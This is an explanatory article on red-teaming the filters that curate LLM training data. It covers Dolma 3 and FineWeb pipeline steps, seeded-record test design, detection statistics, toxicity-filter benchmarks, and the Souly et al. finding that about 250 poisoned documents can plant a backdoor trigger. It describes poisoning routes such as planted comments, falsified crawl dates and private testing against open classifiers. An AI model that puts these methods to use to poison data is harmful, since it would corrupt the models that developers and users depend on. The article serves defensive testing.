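# Red-teaming the checks on AI training data: injected toxic records and altered metadata

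## What the checks on training data do

Large language models learn from text, most of it copied from the public web. Before training, developers turn the raw text into a training set using a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of steps that should reject malformed, harmful or falsified records. Red-teaming a pipeline means testing it as an attacker would. A team adds records it knows to be bad to a test copy of the data and counts how many get through. These records may contain hateful text, text meant to change what a model learns, or ordinary text with a false date, source or licence.

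Companies often treat their curation methods as trade secrets (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*), so public tests mostly run on open pipelines. A current, well-documented example is Dolma 3, the pretraining data for the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Three older datasets matter for later tests: C4, one of the first large web datasets for language models; FineWeb, from the company Hugging Face; and DCLM, a testbed where research groups compare filters on a pool of 240 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). All of them draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that has run since 2007.

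### One web page on its way into a training set

A hypothetical page on a small gardening site has an article on pruning apple trees, a menu, a cookie notice and two reader comments. One commenter recommends a tree wash that does not exist, hoping that a future model will repeat the name.

The crawler stores the page as HTML, and text extraction turns the HTML into plain text, ideally without the menu and the cookie notice. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies with the output of two separate extraction tools, and both tools raised a combined benchmark score by at least 2.5 points. Dolma 3 uses the faster of the two. Extraction uses the structure of the page and then discards it. If comments remain in the plain text, nothing marks them off from the site owner's words, and a later filter that takes only the text as input cannot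 recover the boundary.

Then come the rules. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 252.6 billion web documents and published what each step removed.

| Step in Dolma 3 | What it measures | Share of the starting pool removed |
|---|---|---|
| URL filter | Banned words in the web address | 0.9% |
| Length filters | Very short or very long documents | 40.4% |
| Symbol filters | Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% |
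| Internal repetition | Text that repeats within one document | 12.5% |
| Line rules | Lines full of digits, stock phrases such as "read more" | 2.8% |
| English filter | A classifier's score for English, minimum 0.65 | 2.4% |
| Sentence rules | Sentences with many capitalised words or listed patterns | 3.7% |

About 15% of the documents remain, very likely including the pruning article. None of the rules in the table checks what a document means. The English filter gives one score to a whole document, so a single foreign sentence barely changes it. The filter's share in the table is small partly because it is slow and so runs late, on the documents the other rules have left. FineWeb applied the same threshold much earlier in its sequence, and only about 40% of documents met it, according to *FineWeb2* (2025).

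Rules on length, repetition and symbols go back to Gopher, an older language model, and *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes them as standard across modern pipelines. C4, which is older still, used some cruder rules. One dropped every document containing a curly bracket, which also discarded a good deal of program code.

How developers choose such rules explains much of what the rules miss. Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl and found 16 candidate thresholds that distinguished the two. They trained small models on the filtered data and kept the three rules that raised benchmark scores most. One drops documents in which no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. This method favours rules that remove text that makes models worse on average. The comment about the tree wash has normal punctuation,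 so the punctuation rule would not catch it, and one false sentence among trillions of tokens will not change a model's average score.

Datasets are filtered less thoroughly for harmful content than a newcomer might expect. C4 discards any page that contains a word from a "bad words" list, regardless of context. *Dolma* (2024) lists content filtering separately from quality filtering, and in the first version of the dataset this step used both rules and classifiers to find toxic text. FineWeb filters for harm only by web address, and Penedo and colleagues concede that a significant number of toxic documents remain. Because an address filter doesn't check the text, it would miss an abusive comment on a gardening site.

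The published account of Dolma 3's web processing describes a blocklist of web addresses but no step that scores text for hate or abuse. The closest step is a classifier that sorts documents into 24 topics, one of which is adult content. In a test on 20,000 held-out documents, it identified 57.5% of the pages whose reference label was adult content. The topic labels are used to balance the final mix, so a page is not rejected even when it is correctly labeled as adult content.

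Removing duplicates eliminates most of the remaining documents. The first pass in Dolma 3 computes a hash of each document's text, a short value that changes when the text changes, and keeps one document per hash. This pass alone cuts the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. A second pass looks for near-duplicates, documents whose short word sequences overlap by about 80% or more, and keeps the one with the latest crawl date. A third deletes long passages that recur across the collection. These passes detect copying but don't identify which copy is unaltered. If someone republishes the pruning article with one sentence changed, the two versions are near-duplicates, and the second pass keeps the one crawled later.

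FineWeb removes duplicates only within each Common Crawl snapshot. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing them across all snapshots at once, but found that in a 2013 snapshot, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed. As a result, a page that Common Crawl archived ten times may appear ten times in FineWeb.

The last check is the quality classifier, a trained model that scores how useful a document looks as training text. It learns from reference examples of good and ordinary text. For Dolma 3, the good examples came from three collections of chats and instructions and one of plain-language answers to questions, and the ordinary ones were a 30-gigabyte sample of web pages. The score therefore measures how closely a document resembles a helpful answer, not whether it is true. Within each topic, Ettinger and colleagues discard the lowest-scoring 40% and repeat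 the best documents up to seven times. A planted text that reads like a good answer can therefore pass the check and may even be repeated in the training data.

Li and colleagues found that a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, ranged from 35% to 44% depending only on the details of this classifier. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for identifying good training text. In this literature, "quality" means usefulness for benchmark scores, so readers who take it to mean accuracy will expect too much of the filter.

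The result is a dataset with metadata, that is, data about each record. FineWeb stores the web address, crawl date, snapshot, archive file path, language score and token count. According to its datasheet (Ai2, 2023), the first Dolma uses the web address as the identifier of each web document. Provenance, the documented origin of a record and any later changes to it, depends on fields like these. The dataset can also differ from the training set. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds over 9 trillion tokens before the final selection and repetition, while the training mix has 5.9 trillion, so a bad record in the public pool may never reach a model.

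### Validation and sanitisation

Validation checks that a record and its fields have the required form, range and consistency. Sanitisation removes or alters records judged harmful, low in quality or falsified.

Dolma 3's pipeline includes some validation. Ettinger and colleagues exclude a PDF if their main extraction tool fails on more than one page in 250, and they drop encyclopedia entries of 25 words or fewer, which are often templates or the result of parsing errors. Most of the steps for web data are sanitisation, usually by deletion. One step in FineWeb's pipeline sanitises by alteration, anonymising email addresses and public IP addresses and keeping the rest of the document.

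Validation and sanitising address different faults. An abusive post with a correct address and date is valid but still needs sanitising. A sound article with a false licence needs no sanitising, and a filter that checks only text can't detect the false licence. None of the rules in the table compares a record's date, source or licence with anything outside the record.

### Toxic records and poisoned records

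A toxic record has hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful content. A poisoned record is one that somebody planted or altered to change what a model learns, and it may also be toxic. An insult from a 2014 forum quarrel is toxic but not poisoned, because no attacker planted or altered it. The tree-wash comment is poisoned even though it contains no offensive words.

Toxicity and poisoning call for different checks. Toxicity is in the text, so a filter that reads the text may catch it, even with a poor word list. Poisoning depends on where the text came from and why, and the words may not show either. This is especially true of a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, because the records that teach it can look like any others. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools that feed defective pages to AI crawlers, found that several rebuilt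 curation pipelines did not separate the defective pages from clean ones of the same kind. It recommends checking correctness or provenance. Both checks are much harder to run on billions of pages than a count of punctuation marks.

### What an attacker may be able to do

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, divide a dataset into raw data, encoded data, labels and metadata, and ask what an attacker can do to each. An attacker may only be able to "contribute" material, or may have write access and be able to "make arbitrary changes". They add that an attacker with power over one component usually has a weaker power over the whole dataset. Four kinds of access matter for a curation pipeline.

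Contributing records requires the least access. An attacker can do it without breaking into any system, by posting text on a web page that a crawler will visit. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies public comment sections as a place to do this. The contributed records enter before text extraction and have to get through every later step.

An attacker needs access to the files, or to the server others download them from, to alter stored records. Filters can catch a change made after filtering only if someone runs them again. Checking the files against a stored hash will reveal the change, as long as the attacker could not also replace the hash.

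An attacker who can alter only metadata can still change what a training set contains. In Dolma 3, a page's address determines whether it matches the blocklist, and the crawl date determines which near-duplicate is kept. Toxicity filters and quality classifiers would not detect a false value in either field, because the text itself is unchanged.

Tampering with reference data, such as blocklists or the examples used to train a quality classifier, is the most indirect route and perhaps the one with the widest effect. A quality classifier is a trained model, so whoever changes its examples influences its scores for all documents. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, a language model graded 460,000 pages, a small classifier was trained on most of those grades, and the classifier then selected from 15 trillion tokens. Errors in the grades, whether accidental or deliberate, affect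 both the classifier and the selection.

Ai2 publishes its code and its trained quality classifier, so outsiders can test the pipeline. An adaptive attacker, one who knows the check and shapes the data to pass it, can also use them to test that data privately. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the related point that validation results show an attacker where the weak spots are.

### Pretraining data and fine-tuning data

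Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses much smaller sets of what Ai2 describes as supervised responses, which are example answers for the model to imitate, and comparison data, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. The pretraining mix of Olmo 3 draws on 3.87 billion documents, about two thousand times the 1.95 million examples in Tulu 3 SFT, an instruction set from Ai2's earlier work.

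The larger a dataset is, the less thoroughly a developer can check each record. Ettinger and colleagues used rules and very small classifiers on billions of web pages. On 156 million PDFs, they could use a 12-billion-parameter language model to look for personal data, but only on the first page of each. The grading for FineWeb-Edu used a 70-billion-parameter model on fewer than half a million pages. A set of two million instructions is only about four times as large, so a large model can read every record in full, and people can read a fair sample. The records also have a fixed form, so validation can check that each prompt has an answer and each comparison has exactly one preferred side. These checks don't establish whether the preferred side is the right one, and swapping the label doesn't change the text.

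The same arithmetic favours the attacker in one respect. A hundred bad records make up one in 39 million of the pretraining documents but one in 19,500 of the records in the instruction set. A fine-tuning check therefore has to be far stricter than a pretraining check to leave the same proportion of bad data behind, although that proportion alone does not determine how much a model learns from the bad records.

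Fine-tuning data is also used earlier in training. Olmo 3 has a middle stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and the 100 billion tokens used in that stage include most of Tulu 3 SFT. Most of the named sources of good examples for the Dolma 3 quality classifier were also chat and instruction sets, so a fault in a small collection of conversations could affect which web pages a model trains on.

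## How a red team designs and scores a test

Data engineers test their validators by error injection, which means damaging clean data in known ways and checking which damage the validator flags. *PrismaDV* (2026) describes a benchmark that makes 25 damaged batches from each clean dataset, using 19 types of corruption in structure, numbers, text and format. The validator has to flag damage that harms a program using the data and ignore damage the program can tolerate. A red team tests a curation pipeline in much the same way, but imitates the damage an attacker would do.

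### The threat and the entry point

The team first writes down who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want a model to learn. In the tree-wash example, the attacker is a member of the public who can post comments but can't edit the article, and who wants models to recommend the invented product. The team uses this description to decide where to insert the test records. It inserts them before text extraction if the attacker posts comments, and after filtering if the attacker can rewrite stored files.

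The threat also limits what the result can show. A filter that catches 1,200 abusive posts may still miss every invented tree wash.

Injecting test records at the start of the pipeline is realistic but wasteful. About 15% of ordinary pages in Dolma 3 get past the rules, and at that rate only about 180 of 1,200 test records would reach the later steps. A team can therefore run the test twice, once from the real entry point to see what an attacker would face, and once with the records fed directly to the check under test.

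### Seeded records and clean counterparts

Each bad record the team adds, called a seeded record, has a clean counterpart, which is the same record without the harmful change. The two should differ only in what the check is meant to find. For the tree-wash comment, the counterpart has the same place on the page, length and tone, but recommends a product that exists. For a record with a false licence, the counterpart has the same text and the true licence.

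Without counterparts, a team can't tell whether a bad record was detected or removed by luck. If the extraction tool strips out all reader comments, it removes both the tree-wash comment and the honest comment that replaced it in the other version. Each pair has four possible outcomes.

| Seeded record | Clean counterpart | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Kept | A detection, if the logged reason concerns the harmful change |
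| Removed | Removed for the same reason | Not a detection |
| Kept | Kept | A miss |
| Kept | Removed | A miss and a false positive |

A record removed for an irrelevant reason, such as its format, doesn't count as a detection, even though it stays out of the training set, because the attacker can easily fix the problem. If a length filter removes a 30-word page, the attacker can write 300 words next time, and the false claim will pass because the filter checks only length. The team should fix the format and run the record again, as an attacker would.

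Some researchers remove such records before the test. *FormalRx* (2026) describes a set of faulty translations from ordinary mathematical language into a formal language that a computer can check. A language model planted errors in correct translations, producing about 70,000 candidates. The researchers discarded those that failed to compile, which left 56,000, and a second model checked whether each remaining error was of the intended kind. This left 52,521 usable translations, three quarters of the original candidates. At that rate, a red team that wants 1,200 seeds from a language model would need to ask for about 1,600.

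The simplest design puts one fault in each record, because two faults can hide each other. If a record has both a false date and an abusive sentence, and the toxicity filter removes the record, the team learns nothing about the date check. When a test needs several faults together, the order in which they are injected can matter. *Positional task conditioning for scalable defect detection across product families* (2026), on errors in product catalogues, describes a planner that looks for an order in which the injected errors don't interfere with one another.

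Unusual but sound records are also worth running, because a check may pass every exact counterpart and still flag them. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) describes a test with controls of this kind, which measured whether an AI agent could tell a faulty validator from odd but genuine data. The researchers took batches of 200 files on crystal structures and tampered with the validators' results, for instance by giving 20 rejected files the scores of accepted ones. They also ran 15 untouched batches, including some whose statistics resembled those of the faulty batches, such as batches of structures that really do lack hydrogen. The equivalent for the tree wash comment would be one that recommends a real but obscure product. If a check flags both comments, it is probably reacting to unfamiliar names.

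Some material can't go into a test at all, because the team may not lawfully hold it.

### Tags, isolation and removal

The team has to be able to find every seeded record again without making the records easier for the checks to find. It is better to track the seeds in a ledger outside the data than to label them in the text, because a filter might react to a label such as "test" and spoil the experiment. For each seed, the ledger holds an identifier the pipeline already carries, a hash of the text, the position in the file, the matching counterpart, and the reason a check should record for removing it.

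The team needs more than one identifier for each seed, because processing can change or remove them. FineWeb's pipeline anonymises email addresses, which changes the text and therefore its hash, and text extraction also changes the hash. The web address may survive both steps, but it is lost if the pipeline drops metadata. The team can also place a rare but ordinary-looking phrase in both the seed and its counterpart, and search for it when the other identifiers are gone.

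A seed that gets into the real training set is a poisoned record that the defenders planted themselves. The test copy therefore needs its own storage, and the accounts that run the test should not have write access to the real dataset. Nothing from the copy should go into a public release or into the examples that train a quality classifier.

Isolation also prevents the test from removing genuine pages from the dataset. In Dolma 3, if the team made a seed from a genuine page and gave the seed a newer crawl date, deduplication would keep the seed and remove the genuine page as a near-duplicate. Deleting the seed afterwards would not restore the page.

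Duplicate removal can also distort the test. A seed and its counterpart overlap almost completely, so a near-duplicate pass would delete one of them, and a careless team might mistake the deletion for a detection. The seeds and counterparts therefore need to go in separate copies of the test data. The pass can also delete seeds made from the same template as duplicates of one another.

Dolma 3's quality cut is set as a percentage of each topic, so whether a document stays depends on the other documents in the pool. A team working on a small sample should therefore use the cut-off score from the full run, not calculate a new one.

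At the end of the test, the team deletes the entire copy, along with its caches and duplicate indexes. It then searches the real dataset for every entry in the ledger, by identifier, hash and phrase, and closes the test only once the search finds nothing.

### The run and the log

For every seed and counterpart, the log should record the stage that removed it, the rule or classifier responsible, the record's score, and the threshold. If the pipeline deletes records without logging why, the team can count the removals but can't explain them, so it may have to change the code first. It also helps to let later checks score records that an earlier step removed. Otherwise, a strict length filter near the start leaves too few records to judge the checks after it.

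The team should set the scoring rule before it sees any results. In the materials test, a faulty batch counted as correct only if the agent held back every altered file or reran the whole faulty validation step. An untouched batch counted as correct only if the agent held back nothing and reran nothing. An agent that held back everything would have scored perfectly on the faulty batches and zero on the untouched ones.

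Three measures summarise the log:

- The **miss rate** of a check is the number of seeded records that passed it, divided by the number that reached it.
- The **false-positive rate** is the number of good records that the check wrongly flagged or removed, divided by the number of good records that reached it.
- The **survival rate** of a stage is the number of records that leave it, divided by the number that enter. The survival rate of the whole pipeline is the product of the rates of its stages.

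The following table uses invented numbers for a pipeline with four stages.

| Stage | Seeded records, in and out | Survival | Counterparts, in and out | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and symbol rules | 1,200 → 900 | 75% | 1,200 → 900 | 75% |
| Duplicate removal | 900 → 720 | 80% | 900 → 720 | 80% |
| Harmful-content check | 720 → 36 | 5% | 720 → 684 | 95% |
| Quality classifier | 36 → 27 | 75% | 684 → 513 | 75% |
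| Whole pipeline | 1,200 → 27 | 2.25% | 1,200 → 513 | 42.75% |

The 2.25% miss rate in the bottom row is for the whole pipeline, but only the harmful-content check treated the seeds differently from their counterparts. Its miss rate and false-positive rate (36 of 720) are both 5%. The other three stages removed the same share of good and bad records, so they detected nothing. If an attacker writes pages of the right length, avoids duplicates and scores well on the quality classifier, the bad records will get past those stages and about 5% will survive, more than twice the figure in the bottom row. The results should therefore include both the 2.25% rate for a careless attacker and the 5% rate for a careful one.

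### A second round with testers who know the filter

In the first round, the people who write the seeds know the threat but not the details of the check. In the second, they get the code, the thresholds and any trained classifier, and they may revise a record until it passes. That access is realistic for an open pipeline such as Dolma 3. The second round is especially important for testing outlier detectors, which flag records unlike the rest, because an informed attacker can make a bad record resemble its neighbours.

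In the second round, if testers revise each record until it passes and submit only the successes, the miss rate will be 100% by construction. That result proves that records can get past the checks, but it doesn't measure how reliably the method works. To measure that, the testers develop their method on one set of records, then use it to write a fresh set and run that set once. The materials researchers similarly used a development pool to settle the agent's instructions and reported results only from a separate test pool.

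Software can do some of the searching. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) describes SAVAGE, a system that looks for the realistic error patterns that do the most harm, such as wrong labels or missing values concentrated in one part of the data. It works on whole pipelines, including steps that fill in missing values or remove outliers. Random errors are a weaker test because they are unlikely to hit the combination a pipeline handles badly.

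### How many poisoned documents are enough

A miss rate becomes useful when the team knows how many missed records would do harm. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

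The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

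The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until a trigger phrase appeared in its input, and write gibberish after that. To measure its effect, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

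Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. It did so more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number needed did depend on the training settings. With 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example affects the model, moved that number from 20 to 90.

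Several limits apply to the figure of 250:

- Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, with no curation pipeline in between. The documents in the main experiment contained long stretches of random text, which a quality filter might well have removed. The figure is the number that must arrive, not the number an attacker must send.
- Gibberish and language switching are narrow behaviours that are easy to measure. A subtler behaviour might need more documents.
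- Later training weakens the backdoor. In one test on the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly reduced the effect without eliminating it. The researchers say that they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic later training.
- The largest training set had 260 billion tokens, whereas the Dolma 3 training mix has 5.9 trillion. Using the figure at that scale is an extrapolation.

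Even so, the study means a team should count the poisoned documents that remain, rather than measure only their share of the collection. A pipeline that reduces poison to one document in ten million still leaves hundreds in a collection of several billion.

### From 250 documents to a pass mark

To turn 250 into a pass mark, the team has to assume how many records the attacker will submit. If it assumes 100,000, the miss rate has to be below 0.25% for fewer than 250 to get past the checks on average.

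A run of successes puts an upper bound on a check's miss rate, though no test can show that the rate is zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that the check catches all of n independent seeds is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A bound of 0.25% therefore requires about 3/0.0025, or 1,200, seeds with no misses. If the check misses one seed, the team needs about 1,900 to reach the same bound, and with two misses about 2,500.

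The pass mark changes a great deal with the assumptions.

| Records the attacker submits | Survivors that would do harm | Highest acceptable miss rate | Seeds needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 web documents | 250 | 0.25% | 1,200 |
| 100,000 web documents | 100 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 web documents | 250 | 0.025% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 fine-tuning examples | 50 | 5% | 60 |

The second row is for a cautious team. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for their backdoor to work and 250 were enough, so the threshold is somewhere in between. A team also has reason to be cautious because, at a miss rate of exactly 0.25%, an attacker who submits 100,000 records would get 250 or more through about half the time.

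Dolma 3 makes the count even harder because it repeats its best documents up to seven times. Thirty-six poisoned documents with top quality scores could become 252 in the training mix. The experiments don't show whether seven copies of one document affect a model as much as seven different documents.

All these calculations assume that the seeds are a random sample of the records the attacker will send, and no team has such a sample. Suppose the 1,200 seeds come in ten styles, with 120 of each, and the check catches them all. The bound is 0.25% for the whole set, but 3/120, or 2.5%, for any one style. An attacker who uses only the weakest style could get up to 2,500 of 100,000 records through without contradicting the test. The test gives no bound for a style the team never thought of, and an attacker who knows the check will look for one.

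The seeds also have to be independent. If the team makes 1,200 seeds by changing the product name in one paragraph, the check will probably catch all of them or none, so the test has the statistical weight of a few records. A pass means only that the check catches records like the seeds, so the results should describe how the team wrote the seeds.

### False alarms when poison is rare

A check with a low miss rate can still produce flags that are nearly all wrong. For example, a dataset might have 10 million records, 100 of them poisoned. A check that catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would flag 90 poisoned records and about 100,000 good ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

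The same check would look excellent in a test with equal numbers of good and bad records. Among 1,200 seeds and 1,200 counterparts, it would raise 1,080 true flags and 12 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct. That percentage is so high because poison is common in the test, while it is rare in the real data. A team should therefore report the miss rate and the false-positive rate separately and work out the number of false flags for the real dataset.

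How much the false flags matter depends on whether people review the flagged records or the pipeline deletes them. Reviewing 100,000 flags at one minute each would take almost 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person, to find 90 bad records. Deleting them all would remove 1% of the data, which is small next to the 85% that the rules in Dolma 3 remove anyway. It would leave 10 poisoned records, far fewer than the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. So a check that is useless for finding attackers might still protect a model well enough, provided the good records it deletes are not concentrated in one language or subject.

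A second check on the flagged records would help a reviewer. If it has the same error rates as the first check and their mistakes are unrelated, 81 true flags remain among about 1,000 false ones. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the improvement will usually be smaller.

Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires a lot of clean data. For half the flags in this example to be correct, the check could wrongly flag only about nine good records in a million. By the same 3/n rule, the team would need to test more than 300,000 good records without a false flag to show that with 95% confidence. A few thousand counterparts are too few, so the team also needs a large random sample of ordinary data.

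### The tests in OWASP's guide

Teams can start from the *AI Testing Guide* published by OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. OWASP classes the guide as an incubator project. According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers applications, models, data and infrastructure.

OWASP's guide lists 32 tests, three of which apply directly to curation pipelines. "Testing for Harmful Content in Data" (AITG-DAT-04) is one of the five data tests, "Testing for Poisoned Training Sets" (AITG-MOD-03) is a model test, and "Testing for Fine-tuning Poisoning" (AITG-INF-05) is an infrastructure test. The guide thus treats toxic and poisoned records as separate problems. As a result, if a company gives the data tests to its data team and the model tests to someone else, the people who maintain the filters may never run the tests for poisoning.

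OWASP's *AI security testing* sets out a sequence of steps for testing any AI system. The team defines the scope, studies the system, identifies threats, writes attack scenarios and runs them. It then assesses the risks, fixes what it can and tests again. In a test of a data filter, the seeded records and counterparts are the attack scenarios.

OWASP's *LLM03*, an older entry on poisoned training data, also suggests using automated poisoning as a robustness test, tracking the training loss (a measure of the model's prediction error), and having people review the model's responses. OWASP's *Development-time threats* adds monitoring the training data for statistical anomalies. For backdoors, testing the finished model is a weak substitute for testing the pipeline because, as Souly and colleagues point out, ordinary evaluations can miss them.

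## What filters for toxic text catch and miss

A filter can look for toxic words, but people use the same words to insult someone, report an insult or object to one. A test of a toxicity filter therefore needs both real abuse and harmless text that looks abusive.

### How the three kinds of filter decide

A blocklist is a list of words or phrases, with a rule for how many matches remove a text. C4 discards a page for a single match. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a more lenient rule for a German dataset, based on the share of listed words in a document, so an isolated swear word doesn't remove it. Blocklists take little compute, even on billions of pages, and a developer can always see which word removed a page. But a match doesn't depend on the sentence around the word.

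A toxicity classifier is a model trained on texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It scores each new text, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen cut-off. Because it learns from combinations of words, a classifier can flag an insult that contains no word on a blocklist. It can also learn shortcuts. If most of the labelled examples that mention Muslims are abusive, the classifier may treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse.

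A language model used as a judge checks text against a written policy. The policy can draw distinctions that a word list can't, such as between promoting self-harm and helping people recover from it. Large models are too slow to run on every page, so developers often train a small classifier on the judge's labels, as with FineWeb-Edu. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes this method for a Hindi dataset of 83 million documents, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge.

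Four invented comments show where the methods differ. Suppose that "bumpkin" is a serious insult for country people and that the blocklist includes it.

| Comment | Right decision | Blocklist | Toxicity classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Country people are stupid bumpkins." | Remove | Removes it | Removes it | Removes it |
| "Count the spoons after country people come to tea." | Remove | Keeps it | May keep it, since every word is ordinary | Can catch it if the policy covers implied insults |
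| "Calling your neighbours 'stupid bumpkins' is cruel. Please stop." | Keep | Removes it | Often removes it because of the quoted words | Usually keeps it, but may confuse reporting with endorsing |
| "We bumpkins are holding our plant sale on Saturday." | Keep | Removes it | Often removes it | Keeps it if it recognises that the speakers mean themselves |

The last comment uses a reclaimed word, an insult that the insulted group has adopted for itself. The blocklist gets only one of the four comments right. Taking "bumpkin" off the list would let through the two harmless comments but also the open insult, so neither listing nor removing the word gives the right answer for all three comments that contain it.

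### HateCheck and its 29 tests

In functional testing, a method from software engineering, testers write a group of cases for each thing a program should be able to do and score each group separately. A single overall score can hide that a filter handles swearing well but quotations badly.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, applied this method to hate speech detectors. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They chose to test 29 of 59 candidate abilities, leaving out any on which people disagree about the right answer, such as hateful jokes. Eighteen of the tests contain different forms of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. The researchers made each harmless case as a clean counterpart to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. For example,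 "I hate immigrants" became "I love immigrants".

Most of the cases come from templates with a slot for the group, so the same sentence appears about women, Muslims, disabled people and four other groups. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the case and any others from the same template, which removed 173 cases in total.

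They ran the remaining 3,728 cases through four detectors in late 2020 and early 2021. Two were versions of BERT, an early language model, trained on labelled tweets. The other two, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat, were commercial services. The table gives the percentage of cases each detector got right in six of the tests.

| Test | Right decision | Perspective | BERT, two versions | SiftNinja |
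|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, dehumanising insult | Flag | 98.6 | 91.4 and 80.7 | 10.0 |
| Implied insult | Flag | 85.0 | 71.4 and 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Swearing that targets nobody | Pass | 98.0 | 99.0 and 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Condemnation that quotes hate | Pass | 15.6 | 26.6 and 32.9 | 79.8 |
| Hateful phrase that a "no" or "not" reverses | Pass | 3.8 | 12.8 and 12.0 | 96.2 |
| Reclaimed slur | Pass | 28.4 | 39.5 and 33.3 | 18.5 |

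Over the whole set, Perspective missed about 10% of the hateful cases and wrongly flagged 52% of the harmless ones. It passed nearly all the harmless swearing, so it wasn't simply reacting to rude words. It failed when a few words reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase, and it got every case wrong for three of the five reclaimed slurs in the set. SiftNinja looks better on condemnations of hate only because it let nearly everything through, including 91% of the hate.

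Protection also varied by group. One version of BERT classified only 35% of the template cases about women correctly, compared with about 70% for each of the other groups, even though the sentences differed only in the group they named.

HateCheck tested detectors, not curation pipelines. Its cases average nine words, and a pipeline would probably drop a nine-word document as too short before any toxicity filter ran. In a real crawl, such a sentence appears in the middle of a page. The detectors it scored are also now more than five years old. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. The test design has aged better than the scores, since a red team could place the paired sentences in ordinary web pages and use them as seeds and counterparts.

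Two 2026 studies run known bad records through pipelines. However, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* covers planted claims, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* covers defective pages and published poisoning attacks. The best estimates of error rates for openly toxic text still come from tests of single filters.

### Filters on whole web pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested filters on web pages rather than sentences, and used three classes instead of two. Toxic pages promote a harm, topical pages discuss one without promoting it, and safe pages do neither. For example, a guide to buying drugs is toxic and a debate on drug policy is topical. The harms fall into five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm.

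The researchers took a million random pages from Common Crawl and used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a broad prompt to pick out about 50,000 that might be harmful. From these they drew a varied test set, added some unrelated pages, and had two experts label all 491 pages. They then compared Perspective with GPT-4 Omni given a more detailed prompt.

Perspective missed 49% of the toxic pages and the GPT-4 Omni judge missed 21%. The judge missed 13% of the toxic sexual pages, but 39% of those with hate or violence and 43% of those with ideological harm. Mendu and colleagues trace some of its errors on hate to pages that report a hateful statement without endorsing it, which are similar to the HateCheck examples that quote hate speech to condemn it.

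The 21% is probably too low for the web as a whole. GPT-4 Omni selected the candidates using a broad prompt, so a toxic page that the prompt missed had little chance of entering the test. The prompt had caught all of about 200 harmful pages in an earlier trial, but the researchers had found those pages by searching for the topics in their own scheme. They also refined the detailed prompt to do well on the 491 pages.

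A policy that works with one model can fail with another. With the same detailed prompt, Google's Gemini 2 Flash missed 45% of the toxic pages, its smaller Gemma 2 missed 77%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 missed 97%. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but a team that changes the model it uses as a filter needs to run the whole test again.

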